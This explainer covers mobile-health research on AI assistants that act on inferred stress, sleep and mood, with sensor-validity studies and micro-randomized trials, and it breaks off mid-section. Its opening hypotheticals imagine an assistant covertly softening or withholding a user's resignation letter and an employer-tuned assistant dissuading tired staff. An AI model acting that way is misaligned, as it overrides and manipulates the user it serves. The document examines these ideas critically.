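# AI assistants that act on inferred stress, sleep and mood: evidence and ethics from mobile health

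## What is an assistant that acts on an inferred state?

An *inferred state* is an estimate of a person's stress, sleep, fatigue or mood that a system makes from sensor data, behavior or text. Watches, rings and phones record movement, pulse and sleep around the clock, and software uses the recordings to estimate, for example, whether someone slept badly or is under stress. AI assistants such as ChatGPT can now read some of this data, and they can also guess a user's mood from what the user writes. An assistant acts on an inferred state when the estimate changes what it does, whether or not the user raised the subject. Researchers in mobile health, the field that delivers health support through phones and wearable devices, have studied such systems for more than a decade, including apps that prompt people to walk more or drink less. General-purpose assistants are newer to this and can do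 much more than send prompts.

A woman's ring records that she slept four hours. At eight the next morning, she dictates an angry resignation letter and tells her AI assistant, which has access to the ring's data and her email, to send it to her manager. The assistant could send the letter as it is, send it and mention to her that she slept little, ask whether she would rather wait a day, or soften two sentences before sending it, a change she may never notice. The right choice depends on how accurate the assistant's guess about her state is and what the assistant is meant to achieve, neither of which is obvious.

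### The loop

The assistant's signals are the ring's readings, the hour, and the wording of the letter. From the readings, the ring's software infers that she slept four hours. To act on the letter, the assistant must also infer that the short night left her tired, that tiredness is clouding her judgment, and that she wrote the letter for that reason and not because of the job. Devices get the sleep estimate wrong often enough to matter, but the later inferences can be wrong even if the ring is accurate. She may have been planning the letter since spring, or she may have slept badly because the job is unbearable, in which case the short night is a reason to resign.

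The assistant then chooses among the available responses and acts. Her reaction is a new signal. She may thank the assistant, insist, or stop answering, and her pulse may rise because the assistant has just questioned whether she is calm.

That last possibility shows a problem with loops: once the system has acted, the data it collects partly reflect its own actions. If it treats the raised pulse as further evidence of stress, it has more reason to hold the letter back, which will raise her pulse again. Users can also change the data by adapting their behavior. A user who learns that the assistant delays her email after short nights can leave her ring off at night, and the assistant's record will then omit the nights she chose not to track.

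### Four things an assistant can adjust

The simplest thing the assistant can adjust is *when it speaks*. It could bring up the short night at breakfast, before there is any letter, or save a dull reminder about her car insurance for a better day. It can also adjust *what it says*. It could point out that her contract requires a month's notice, offer a shorter draft, or mention her four hours of sleep. It can change its *tone*, giving the same facts in gentler, shorter sentences. And it can change *whether and when it carries out an instruction*, by sending the letter at once, scheduling it for tomorrow, asking first or declining.

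Mistakes in these four differ in how much harm they do. A badly timed remark causes a moment's irritation. A wrong tone may also do little harm, but it is hard to detect because she has no other version of the reply to compare it with. Sending a resignation can do serious harm if she regrets it, because nobody can unsend it. Waiting isn't a neutral choice either, because holding back an instruction can also do serious harm. If she has to give notice by noon to leave at the end of the month, a day's delay keeps her in the job for another month.

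Asking her first is often a smaller imposition, but the same question on every bad morning adds up to what researchers call *burden*, the demands that interruptions, questions and prompts place on a person. An assistant could instead ask before sending *any* letter of resignation, because such letters are hard to take back, and it wouldn't need data from a ring to do that. A designer who wants to use the sleep data therefore has to show that asking after short nights works better than asking every time or never asking.

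### The vocabulary of mobile health

Mobile health researchers call support that adjusts to a person's state a *just-in-time adaptive intervention*, or JITAI. Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2016), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*, define it as a design that aims to give the right type and amount of support at the right time by adapting to the person's changing internal state and surroundings. Their framework divides such a system into six parts, and the letter can be analyzed using all of them.

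The *distal outcome* is the long-term result that ultimately matters. For the woman with the ring, it might be that in six months she is content with how she left, or with having stayed. The *proximal outcome* is the short-term result that an action is meant to change, such as whether she rereads the letter before sending it. Designers hope that the proximal outcome leads to the distal one. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health*, the protocol for a systematic review, says only that the proximal outcome may be a mediator of the distal one, meaning a step through which the effect passes. For example, she might reread every letter and still be no happier in six months.

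A *decision point* is a moment at which the system chooses whether and how to act. Her instruction to send creates one. Others come by the clock, say every morning at seven, or whenever the ring uploads its data. The *tailoring variable* is the information about her on which the choice depends, here last night's sleep. The *intervention options* are the things the system could do at that moment, including nothing. Last, a *decision rule* connects the tailoring variable to the options:

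> If the ring recorded less than five hours of sleep, and the message is hard to reverse, ask before sending. Otherwise send.

Writing the rule down is useful mainly because it makes the arbitrary choices easy to see, such as the five-hour cutoff and the use of the ring's figure instead of her own account of how she feels. Nahum-Shani and colleagues complained that developers had built many JITAIs with minimal use of evidence, theory or accepted treatment guidelines. A cutoff chosen because it is a round number is the sort of thing they had in mind.

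An assistant built on a language model may have no written rule for how sleep data changes its replies. The model receives the sleep record together with the request and produces a reply. Any threshold is in the trained parameters, and a tester can find it only by submitting the same request with three hours of sleep, then four, then eight, and comparing the replies.

Many of the systems studied so far also relied on different data from what a ring supplies. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a scoping review of 62 JITAIs, found that 55 percent tailored their support on self-reports alone, and only 13 relied purely on passive monitoring. An assistant that reads a ring and asks the user nothing resembles those 13, so much of the field's experience comes from systems unlike it. The review also found that 71 percent of the projects set out to learn whether the intervention was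 feasible, acceptable or usable, which is a more modest aim than learning whether it helps.

*Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions* defines three further terms for the moments when support might be worth giving. In a *state of vulnerability*, a person is susceptible to a bad outcome. In a *state of opportunity*, the person is open to a change for the better. The protocol's example is an adult with social anxiety disorder who is out in a public place, where an app could prompt them to approach someone. *Receptivity* is the person's ability and willingness to take in the support and use it. A designer who has the assistant question the letter is treating the short night as a state of vulnerability. But a person can be vulnerable without being receptive. Someone furious and exhausted may need a second opinion more than usual and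 be less willing to hear one, especially from her email software.

The gambling paper also classes JITAIs as "push" designs, meaning that the system starts the exchange. In a "pull" design, the person gets support only after asking for it. The letter involves both, since she opened the conversation and asked for a delivery service, but the assistant would be pushing if it commented on her sleep.

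The framework describes what support to offer, how much of it and when. It doesn't cover a fourth adjustment that an assistant with access to a mailbox can make, which is to hold back a user's instructions. An app that prompts people to take a walk has no such instructions to hold back, and the mobile health literature has terms for this adjustment but few precedents.

### What current products do

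Much of what makers advertise is answering questions about the user's data. The user asks how she has been sleeping, and the assistant answers from her records. Samsung (2026) opened a test version of its Health Assistant to US users in July. It mainly works this way, giving explanations and recommendations based on sleep, activity, nutrition, mindfulness and vital signs. Samsung says it will later explore coaching toward behavior change and advice that takes the user's calendar into account.

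An assistant acts on an inferred state when it treats the user differently because of the data. The clearest documented case is the health coach that Google built with its Gemini models. Google's *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit* describes a user who wakes with low "readiness" after a poor night's sleep, which prompts the coach to automatically suggest changes to the week's exercise plan to help with recovery. This example has nearly every part of a JITAI. The readiness score is the tailoring variable, the morning is the decision point, and an easier week is one of the options. The use is also narrow, because the coach only suggests changes to exercise, and Google says the general Gemini app can't access this data directly.

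ChatGPT also kept health information separate at first, but OpenAI had dropped that separation by July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on January 7, announced a separate space for a small group of early users and promised that health information would "never flow back" into their other chats. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), which opened the feature to adult users in the United States, reported that more than 70 percent of health conversations among people with access had taken place outside that space. Connected data can now inform any conversation. OpenAI gives the examples of considering a dietary restriction when choosing a restaurant and a recent injury when planning a family weekend. Sleep data from an Oura or Whoop device can reach ChatGPT through Apple Health or, since November, through Health Connect on Android, but OpenAI's help page, *Health in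 ChatGPT*, warns that some proprietary scores may not transfer. The assistant might therefore see that a user slept four hours but not the sleep score the ring calculated for that night.

ChatGPT may also contact users first, sending "proactive updates" when it detects a new health trend. In September OpenAI introduced *dots*, agents that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that from late October a dot could text some users without being prompted. Health became available in dots in November, and *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this lets them use the connected data for reminders and suggestions.

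ChatGPT now has access to a sleep record, can act in other apps and can message the user first. OpenAI describes it adapting timing and content, but gives no example of it softening its tone after a bad night or holding back an instruction because of one. OpenAI does describe a check before ChatGPT passes health information to someone else, such as when it sends a training plan to a running partner, but that check protects the data and is unrelated to the user's state of mind. ChatGPT uses connected data "when relevant", and OpenAI doesn't specify whether four hours of sleep would be relevant to a letter of resignation.

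The terms on which ChatGPT receives the data have loosened over the year:

| 2026 | Where ChatGPT may use health data | Permission | Training on conversations that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Only inside the separate Health space | Automatic there, once the user connects a source | No |
| July | Any chat | Asks each time, unless the user turns this off | No, whatever the user's settings |
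| September | Any chat | New connections follow the user's general plugin setting, by default "Allow low-risk actions" | No, whatever the user's settings |
| November | Any chat, and dots | As in September | Possible, depending on the user's settings |

In early November, OpenAI's help page still repeated the July promise. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on November 19, excludes the synced records themselves from training and ad targeting, but OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to them to improve its models unless the user has switched that off. If the woman with the ring argued with ChatGPT about whether she was too tired to resign, that conversation could become training material. Google tells users of its coach that human reviewers access conversations with its AI.

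### Why this is an alignment question

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people they serve want. An instruction is usually the best evidence of what someone wants, but here the assistant also guesses whether the instruction should count. An assistant that delays the letter is predicting that the woman will be grateful tomorrow, after she has rested. It may be right, and friends make the same kind of guess. Whether even a correct guess entitles anyone to act on it is a question about autonomy that people disputed long before software existed.

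Every JITAI has an ultimate aim, its distal outcome, which someone chose. In a health trial, the researchers write it down in advance and the participants agree to take part. In a commercial product, the company chooses it, and the user may never learn whether the system is tuned to improve her sleep, increase her satisfaction or keep her subscribed. An employer could also choose the aim, and might like an assistant that talks tired employees out of resigning. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy for their staff. OpenAI offers Health only on its personal plans, so a company's dot does not get the ring's data through that route today.

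A more accurate ring would help the assistant make fewer wrong guesses about the wearer's state, but it would not correct a bad goal. It could make things worse if the assistant serves someone else's purpose, because the assistant could tell more precisely on which mornings the wearer is likely to give in.

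## How well can devices and models infer stress, sleep and mood?

On average, consumer devices estimate sleep duration fairly well, though they can be wrong by an hour or more on a single night. They are much worse at estimating tiredness, and the best-studied stress score has almost no relation to how stressed people say they feel. So in the resignation example, the ring gives decent evidence that the woman slept about four hours but weak evidence about her state of mind.

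### From pulse to score

A watch or ring infers stress indirectly, from physical signals. It shines light into the skin and records how much returns, which changes with each pulse of blood, and an accelerometer records movement. Some devices also measure skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. *Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* explains that the device sends these readings through a phone app to a server, where the maker's proprietary algorithms turn them into figures for sleep and activity. Algorithms infer sleep from little movement, a slower pulse and higher *heart rate variability* (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats.

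Heart rate variability (HRV) roughly reflects the balance between the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action and the part that calms it. It can be calculated in different ways from the gaps between heartbeats. SDNN is the standard deviation of the gaps. RMSSD is found by squaring the differences between neighboring gaps, averaging the squares and taking the square root. For four successive gaps of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds, SDNN is about 29 milliseconds and RMSSD about 54. *The Big Holes in Wearable Heart Rate Variability And Readiness Scores* (Topol, 2026) reports that Apple has relied on SDNN and nearly all other makers use RMSSD. An assistant that reads "HRV" from two devices may therefore be comparing different quantities.

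Most wearables time the pulse in the skin instead of the heart's electrical signal, and the two agree reliably only when the wearer is at rest. Topol cites a study of 13 healthy adults in which the two measurements had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97, but another study of more than 900 adults found poor agreement and concluded that the pulse is not a valid substitute for the electrical signal, as he also notes.

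The maker then combines such measures into a score. Garmin's stress score runs from 0 to 100 and is based on heart rate, HRV and activity. The watch calculates it every three minutes, and Garmin labels scores up to 25 as rest and scores above 75 as high stress. A related score, "body battery", is meant to represent the wearer's remaining energy. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, report that the published description of the stress algorithm has too little detail to reproduce it. They also found that about 57 percent of stress scores were 25 or below, with an abrupt break in the distribution at exactly 25. They speculate that this keeps the watch from labeling people as stressed too often. Readiness scores, such as the 0-to-10 score Apple announced in September 2026, also combine several measures, and most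 rely heavily on HRV. An assistant that acts on any of these scores relies on cutoffs that the maker chose for its own reasons.

### Why arousal does not reveal distress

Heart rate and skin conductance mainly reflect *arousal*, meaning how activated the body is. Arousal rises during a quarrel, a good party or a climb up the stairs. An accelerometer can help identify the climb, but the quarrel and the party may produce similar readings. Eiko Fried, one of the researchers on the Garmin study, says in Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you’re stressed?* that someone with a raised heart rate could be afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused.

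In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee and colleagues compared a Garmin watch's stress scores with self-reported mood outside the laboratory. For 28 days, 95 Dutch university students wore the watch and reported their mood five times a day. Higher stress scores went with positive moods of moderate and high intensity, and lower scores went with feeling calm or relaxed. The scores had no association with negative moods, including agitated ones. The score did distinguish relaxed students from those who weren't, but the researchers call the name "Stress Score" incorrect and misleading.

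Stress can also come with less arousal. *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues, 2023) followed 83 first-year medical and biomedical students through one exam week and one ordinary week. The students wore a wristband that recorded pulse and skin conductance, and they answered six surveys a day. In the exam week they reported more stress and worse mood, as expected, but their average arousal fell, with fewer bursts of skin conductance and lower peak heart rates. A system that treated low arousal as low stress would have rated the exam week as less stressful than the ordinary week.

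The researchers attribute the fall in skin responses during exams to a loss of pleasant excitement, which also raises arousal. Skin responses were larger when students reported stress, but the students had fewer good moments to raise the average. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the loss of positive mood accounted for only about 7 percent of the fall in the size of the responses and did not explain the fall in their number.

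Better sensors can still miss psychological stress. Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, fitted six healthy adults with a chest-worn heart monitor and a wristband. On separate days the participants rested, cycled hard, or sat through a mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test. The researchers trained a classifier on five people, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each participant. It recognized 83 percent of the ten-minute cycling windows but only half of the psychological stress windows, labeling the other half as rest. Average heart rate peaked at 176 beats per minute during cycling but only 97 during the interview session.

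Adding measurements of the stress hormone cortisol in saliva raised the share of psychological stress recognized to 83 percent. Six people are too few to trust the exact percentages. Cortisol would also be of little use to an assistant because it peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the task began, by which time a user could already have sent a letter to their manager.

A larger laboratory study, *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues, 2025), had more favorable results for the sensors. Among its 60 participants, Garmin's stress score differed significantly between stressful tasks and rest. But a score that differs on average between two conditions can still be a poor guide to any one moment. Garmin's score had only marginal value for predicting how stressed participants felt, and heart rate alone did better.

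### Three months of students and their watches

The largest of these comparisons is by Siepe and colleagues. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for about three months and answered up to four short surveys a day on their phones. This method, *momentary self-report*, asks people how they feel during ordinary life instead of asking them to remember it later. The students rated three statements from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared these ratings with the watch's readings. For stress and tiredness, they averaged the readings over the half hour around each survey. Up to 781 students had enough data, depending on the measure.

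| Statement rated by the student | Students | Garmin measure | Change in the Garmin measure per extra point | Standardized association | Estimated share of students with a reversed association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | 730 | Stress score (0–100) | +0.49 points | 0.026 | 35% |
| "I feel tired right now" | 781 | Body battery (0–100) | −1.55 points | −0.082 | 17% |
| "Last night, I slept well" | 709 | Hours asleep | +0.33 hours, or 20 minutes | 0.26 | 6% |

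A standardized association of 1 would mean that the two measures rise and fall in step, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. For tiredness, the association should be negative, since a tired person should have a low battery. The last column is calculated from the average association and its spread across students, assuming that individual associations are normally distributed. By this estimate, about a third of students had slightly *lower* stress scores when they felt more stressed. Many others had an association close to zero, and the researchers conclude that the two measures of stress did not overlap for most individuals.

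If a student went from "not at all" stressed to "very much", the model would predict a rise of about 3 points on Garmin's 100-point scale. The midday score was nearly 19 points higher than the morning score, whatever the student felt. In a model without time of day, the students' answers explained about 0.1% of the variation in the scores.

The true link may be somewhat stronger than the study found. The Vivosmart 4 dates from 2018, as the5krunner notes in *Garmin Vivosmart can't measure stress* (2025), and newer devices may do better. The students were mostly calm, with an average stress rating of 2.4 out of 7, and the study excluded people with moderate or severe depression, so there were few episodes of severe stress to detect. The study also measured stress with a single question. However, the researchers tried 15 ways of lining up the watch data with the surveys and never found an association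 above 0.67 points.

Studies that use heart rate variability (HRV) itself have similar results. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*, a pilot study protocol, reports that in these studies HRV tends to fall when people feel more stressed, but often only slightly. A researcher can detect such a weak link with thousands of observations, but an assistant can't rely on it to make a decision about one letter.

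### Sleep

Sleep is easier to check because laboratories have an accepted standard, polysomnography, which records brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone. In *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025), 62 adults spent a night in a sleep laboratory wearing two to four devices each. The errors below are in minutes of total sleep, and a plus sign means the device overestimated it.

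| Device | Nights compared | Average error | Range expected to contain 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | +6 | −125 to +137 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | +11 | −70 to +93 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | +20 | −38 to +78 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | +24 | −101 to +150 |
| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | +38 | −83 to +160 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | +40 | −93 to +172 |

The devices recorded too much sleep because they often mistook lying still for being asleep. They recognized more than 90 percent of the time people slept but only 29 to 52 percent of the time people lay awake. The Garmin watch recorded an average of 4 minutes awake after people first fell asleep, when the true figure was 42. Someone who lies awake without moving may therefore be recorded as having slept well. Although staff charged and synced the devices at each visit, 18 of the 43 Garmin recordings were missing or incomplete.

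Rings seem to do better. *The Oura Ring Versus Medical‐Grade Sleep Studies* (Khan, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies with 388 mostly healthy people and found that the Oura ring's total sleep time differed from the reference by only 3 minutes on average. The error on a single night could be much larger, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the average. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review, gives figures for the third-generation Oura in which errors don't cancel out. The ring recognized about 94 percent of sleep and 73 to 75 percent of wakefulness, but identified the stage of sleep correctly only 53 percent of the time.

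An assistant can therefore trust an estimate of "about four hours" of sleep more than a judgment of "too little deep sleep". A strict five-hour cutoff is hard to defend with either kind of device, because many nights close to five hours will be misclassified. It is also unclear how large the errors are on very short nights, because participants in Schyvens and colleagues' laboratory study slept about seven hours on average.

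### Personal baselines

People differ so much in HRV and sleep that one cutoff for everyone makes little sense. The usual remedy is a *personal baseline*, which compares each reading with the same person's usual range:

> Deviation = (today's value − the person's average) ÷ the person's standard deviation

If the woman with the ring averages seven hours of sleep, with a standard deviation of 45 minutes, a four-hour night is 4 standard deviations below her average. For a new parent who averages five hours with the same standard deviation, it is only 1.3 below. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a study of a stress-support chatbot connected to a ring, recommends comparing bodily data with the person's own baseline and reading it alongside their own account.

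A device needs time to learn a person's baseline, and if that person has been under strain for months, a bad day will look normal compared with it. More importantly, a baseline only corrects for differences between people's averages. Siepe and colleagues had already compared each student with that student's own average and still found almost no link for stress. If someone's pulse runs higher on happy days, subtracting their average won't make it a measure of distress.

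A system has to learn what the signals mean for each person, which requires examples with known answers. Tutunji and colleagues trained models to tell whether a given moment came from a student's exam week or an ordinary week. With sensor data alone, models trained on other students were wrong 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Models trained on the student's own data were wrong 36 percent of the time, and adding the student's mood reports cut this to 30 percent.

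These figures probably overstate how well the personal models work. Each student contributed one exam week and one ordinary week, and the researchers trained each model on all but one of the student's moments, then tested it on the one left out. The model could have learned any difference between the two weeks, such as a different timetable or colder weather. A stricter test would be to train the model on one exam period and have it predict the next. The benefit of adding mood reports is more credible because it also appeared in the models trained on other students.

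### Text, voice and face

A chatbot can use what people write about their situation, which a watch doesn't record. If a user writes that her manager has just given her project to someone else, the assistant can infer that she is upset and why. Her pulse could show only that something had roused her. Voice and facial expression give less of this context than text does, since fast, loud speech can come from anger or delight, and people sometimes smile out of politeness.

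Developers often test emotion recognition in text by having raters label passages as angry, sad or neutral, then counting how often a model agrees with them. This test has a validity problem because it measures how well a model predicts the way a passage comes across to strangers, while an assistant needs to know how the writer feels. If someone in despair writes a courteous, measured letter, raters may call it neutral, and a model that agrees with them will be scored as correct despite being wrong about the writer. The opposite error can occur when someone calm writes a furious letter for effect. A high score against raters' labels therefore can't justify an assistant delaying someone's email.

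A better test would ask people to report their mood as they write or speak, then compare the model's predictions with those reports. It should also include a baseline model given only the topic and the time of day. Most people who write about a funeral are sad, so a model can predict their mood from the topic without detecting any emotion in the wording.

### When the body and the person disagree

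Testing against people's own reports assumes that the reports are right, but there is good reason to doubt that they always are. People can report only what they notice, and *MEM-STRESS* cites evidence that they have limited insight into their bodily signals. The questions are often weak too. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life*, a scoping review of smartphone-based methods, found that relatively few studies had robust evidence that their questions were valid or reliable. Many researchers had borrowed items from questionnaires that were not designed to measure momentary stress and changed only the time frame.

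Sensors can also pick up real changes that people don't feel. Siepe and colleagues describe a study of the same Garmin watch in which stress scores stayed high for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch may well have registered a bodily response to the vaccine. In the exam study, predicting which week it was from the students' own stress ratings gave an error rate of 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for the personal sensor models. This doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, since a student can have a relaxed afternoon during exams.

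Siepe and colleagues argue that "stress" may refer to a bodily response when sensors measure it and to an experience when people report it. They don't treat either measure as the truth, and they argue that sensor data might help predict later health even where it doesn't match how people feel. Fried doubts that researchers should call wearable data "objective", given its measurement errors and gaps.

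The right standard depends on what the assistant is about to do. If it is about to tell the woman that she feels stressed, her own answer should outweigh the ring's reading, because the claim is about her experience. If it is adjusting a training plan after an illness, her body's recovery matters more, and she may underestimate how much rest she needs. The case for delaying her letter depends on whether her judgment is impaired, which neither a pulse reading nor a seven-point stress rating measures. A developer could get closer to measuring this by checking whether people regret messages sent after short nights more often than similar messages sent after a good night's sleep.

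### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a detector much better than these would often be wrong if the state it looks for is uncommon. Suppose a person is stressed in 10 percent of moments. The detector has a *sensitivity* of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 80 percent of stressed moments, and a *specificity* of 80 percent, meaning that it correctly leaves 80 percent of the other moments unflagged. Out of 100 moments:

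| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Not stressed | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The detector flags 26 moments and is right about 8 of them, or 31 percent. More than two-thirds of the times the assistant acted on a flag, it would be treating a person who wasn't stressed as if they were. The general formula, with *p* for the share of moments in which the person is stressed, is:

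> Share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Overall accuracy hides this, because the detector classifies 80 of the 100 moments correctly, while a useless program that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly. Laboratory results can mislead in a similar way, because experimenters keep participants under stress for a good part of the study. If people were stressed half the time, 80 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct.

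Frequent checking adds to the problem. A watch that produces a score every three minutes makes 320 checks in a 16-hour day. At the rates in the table, it would raise about 83 flags, about 58 of them false. Raising the specificity helps most. If it were 95 percent and the sensitivity stayed the same, 64 percent of flags would be correct. Designers usually raise specificity by requiring stronger evidence before the system flags anything, so it misses more of the moments when the person is stressed.

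The assistant could also check only when stress is more likely, such as when someone dictates an angry resignation letter. If 60 percent of people writing such letters were stressed, 86 percent of the original detector's flags would be correct. But it would miss one in five stressed writers, whom the assistant would catch if it always asked.

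## How can a trial show whether acting on a state helps?

Acting on an estimate of someone's state may not help, even if the estimate is accurate. Mobile health researchers test whether acting helps with a *micro-randomized trial* (MRT), which repeatedly randomizes whether the system acts for each person. They then compare the moments when it acted with the moments when it could have acted but didn't. This comparison gives the short-term effect of acting and shows whether that effect is larger in some states than in others.

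### Why simpler comparisons mislead

Suppose an app offers a breathing exercise whenever a user rates their stress at 7 out of 10, and an hour later the average rating is 5. The exercise may have had no effect, because the ratings would probably have fallen anyway. Stress usually fades, and the app offered the exercise when stress was unusually high.

Comparing prompted moments with unprompted ones can lead to the opposite error, because users were already more stressed before the app prompted them. If ratings average 3 when the app sends nothing, users are 2 points more stressed after an exercise than without one, and the app looks harmful. An assistant's records would have the same flaw. If it held back letters mainly after bad nights, comparing the letters it delayed with those it sent would largely mean comparing bad mornings with good ones.

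A standard randomized controlled trial avoids both errors by randomly assigning people to the app or a control group. But Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues point out in *Micro-Randomized Trials* that such a trial measures the average effect of the whole package. It might show that an app lowered stress over three months without showing that only the morning prompts helped and the evening ones were a nuisance. Researchers can check whether the app worked better for older people, because the app doesn't affect age. Checking whether it worked better on stressful days is much harder, because the app may have changed which days were stressful, so the stressful days in the two groups may no longer be comparable.

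### HeartSteps and the randomized moment

Klasnja and colleagues proposed the MRT in 2015. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* (Zhang, Dziak and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 80 published studies that have discussed or used it since. The founding example is the trial of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team designed it.

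The team originally planned a decision point for every waking minute. It settled on five a day because earlier data showed that working people's step counts varied most during the morning commute, at lunch, in mid-afternoon, during the evening commute and after dinner. Each participant set the exact times. Over 42 days, this gave 210 decision points per person.

Each time, the app checked *availability*, or whether a suggestion would be appropriate. Participants were unavailable if they seemed to be driving, were already walking or had just stopped, or had switched suggestions off for a few hours. The app sent nothing at those moments, and the analysis excludes them. The trial therefore can't show how a suggestion affects someone who was annoyed enough to switch suggestions off.

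If the participant was available, the app randomly suggested walking for a few minutes (probability 0.3), suggested stretching or moving briefly (0.3), or did nothing (0.4). The team chose these probabilities to limit the burden on participants. It wanted people to see about two suggestions a day, but in pilot testing they missed roughly one a day because the phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the app sent three on average. In BariFit, a similar trial for people who had had weight-loss surgery, the researchers expected participants to tolerate only about 1.5 activity suggestions a day, so they lowered the probability of sending a suggestion to 0.3.

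The proximal outcome was the number of steps a wristband recorded in the next 30 minutes. The team thought 5 or even 15 minutes might not give people enough time to act. Over a full hour, unrelated walking could have hidden the effect of a two-minute stretch.

Forty-four adults took part, and the main analysis covers 37 of them. On average, a suggestion raised the 30-minute step count by 14 percent, or about 35 steps, which is perhaps twenty seconds of walking. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of about 1 percent to a rise of about 31 percent, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect shrank from a 66 percent rise on the first day to a 16 percent rise by the middle of the trial. Suggestions to walk raised the count by 24 percent, while suggestions to stretch or move briefly had no detectable effect.

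A micro-randomized trial can be informative with few participants because it compares each person with themselves as well as with others. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for calculating how many participants such a trial needs. For HeartSteps, Klasnja and colleagues calculated that 43 people would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a standardized effect of 0.1, which is small by the usual conventions, even if participants were available only half the time.

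Randomizing with a constant probability can work poorly when the state of interest is rare. *The stratified micro-randomized trial design* (Dempsey, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes a ten-day trial for people trying to quit smoking. Sensors on the chest and wrists classify every minute as stressed or not, and the phone can send a reminder to do a stress-reduction exercise. Participants should receive about three reminders a day. Because stressed minutes are much less common, a constant probability would place most reminders in calm ones. The trial therefore randomizes separately in each state, with probabilities that give an average of 1.5 reminders a day in stressed minutes and 1.5 in the rest.

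### What the trial estimates

Every decision point has two *potential outcomes*: what would happen next if the system acted, and what would happen if it didn't. Only one of them ever occurs, so nobody can observe the effect at a single moment. But because chance decides which one occurs, researchers can estimate the average difference:

> β(*t*, *s*) = E[ *Y*ₜ₊₁(1) − *Y*ₜ₊₁(0) | *I*ₜ = 1, *S*ₜ = *s* ]

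Here *t* is the decision point, *Y*ₜ₊₁(1) is the next outcome if the system acts at *t*, and *Y*ₜ₊₁(0) is the next outcome if it doesn't. *I*ₜ = 1 means the person is available, *S*ₜ is the person's state just before the decision, and E is the average. β is the average difference in the next outcome between acting and not acting, among available people in state *s* at that moment.

Qian and colleagues call this a *causal excursion effect*, because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule. The effect can depend on what the system did earlier. A suggestion may work well for someone who gets one every other day and fail for someone who gets four a day and has stopped reading them. *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health* (Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues, 2016) therefore advises researchers to report the treatment schedule along with the effect. If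 an assistant questions users' decisions on half of all mornings during a trial, the result may not hold for a product that does so on one morning in twenty.

### Finding the states that matter

A *moderator* is a variable on which the size or direction of an effect depends. To test one, researchers let the effect vary with it:

> Effect = β₀ + β₁ × *S*

If *S* is 1 after a short night and 0 otherwise, β₀ is the effect after an ordinary night and β₁ is how much the effect changes after a short one. A designer who wants to use sleep data needs evidence that β₁ differs from zero. Evidence that people feel worse after short nights isn't enough, because they might feel equally worse whatever the assistant does.

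In HeartSteps, the effect of a suggestion to walk seemed to depend on location. A suggestion raised the step count by about 53 percent at home or at work, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.049) and comes from an exploratory analysis. Qian and colleagues treat it as an early indication, and a second HeartSteps trial took location into account.

The trial randomizes when the system acts but not how people sleep, so if the assistant helps more after short nights, the cause might be that short nights tend to come before busy workdays. A designer who only needs to know when to act can still use that pattern as long as it persists, but it doesn't show that tiredness itself makes people more open to help.

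Estimating these effects takes some care. Analysts usually include recent measurements, such as steps in the previous half hour, because they explain much of the variation in the outcome. But earlier suggestions may have changed those measurements, and the standard regression methods for repeated data can then give the wrong effect however many people take part. Boruvka and colleagues developed *weighted and centered least squares* to avoid this. In outline, it fits the following equation:

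> Outcome = rough prediction from the person's history + (*A* − *p*) × (β₀ + β₁ × *S*) + error

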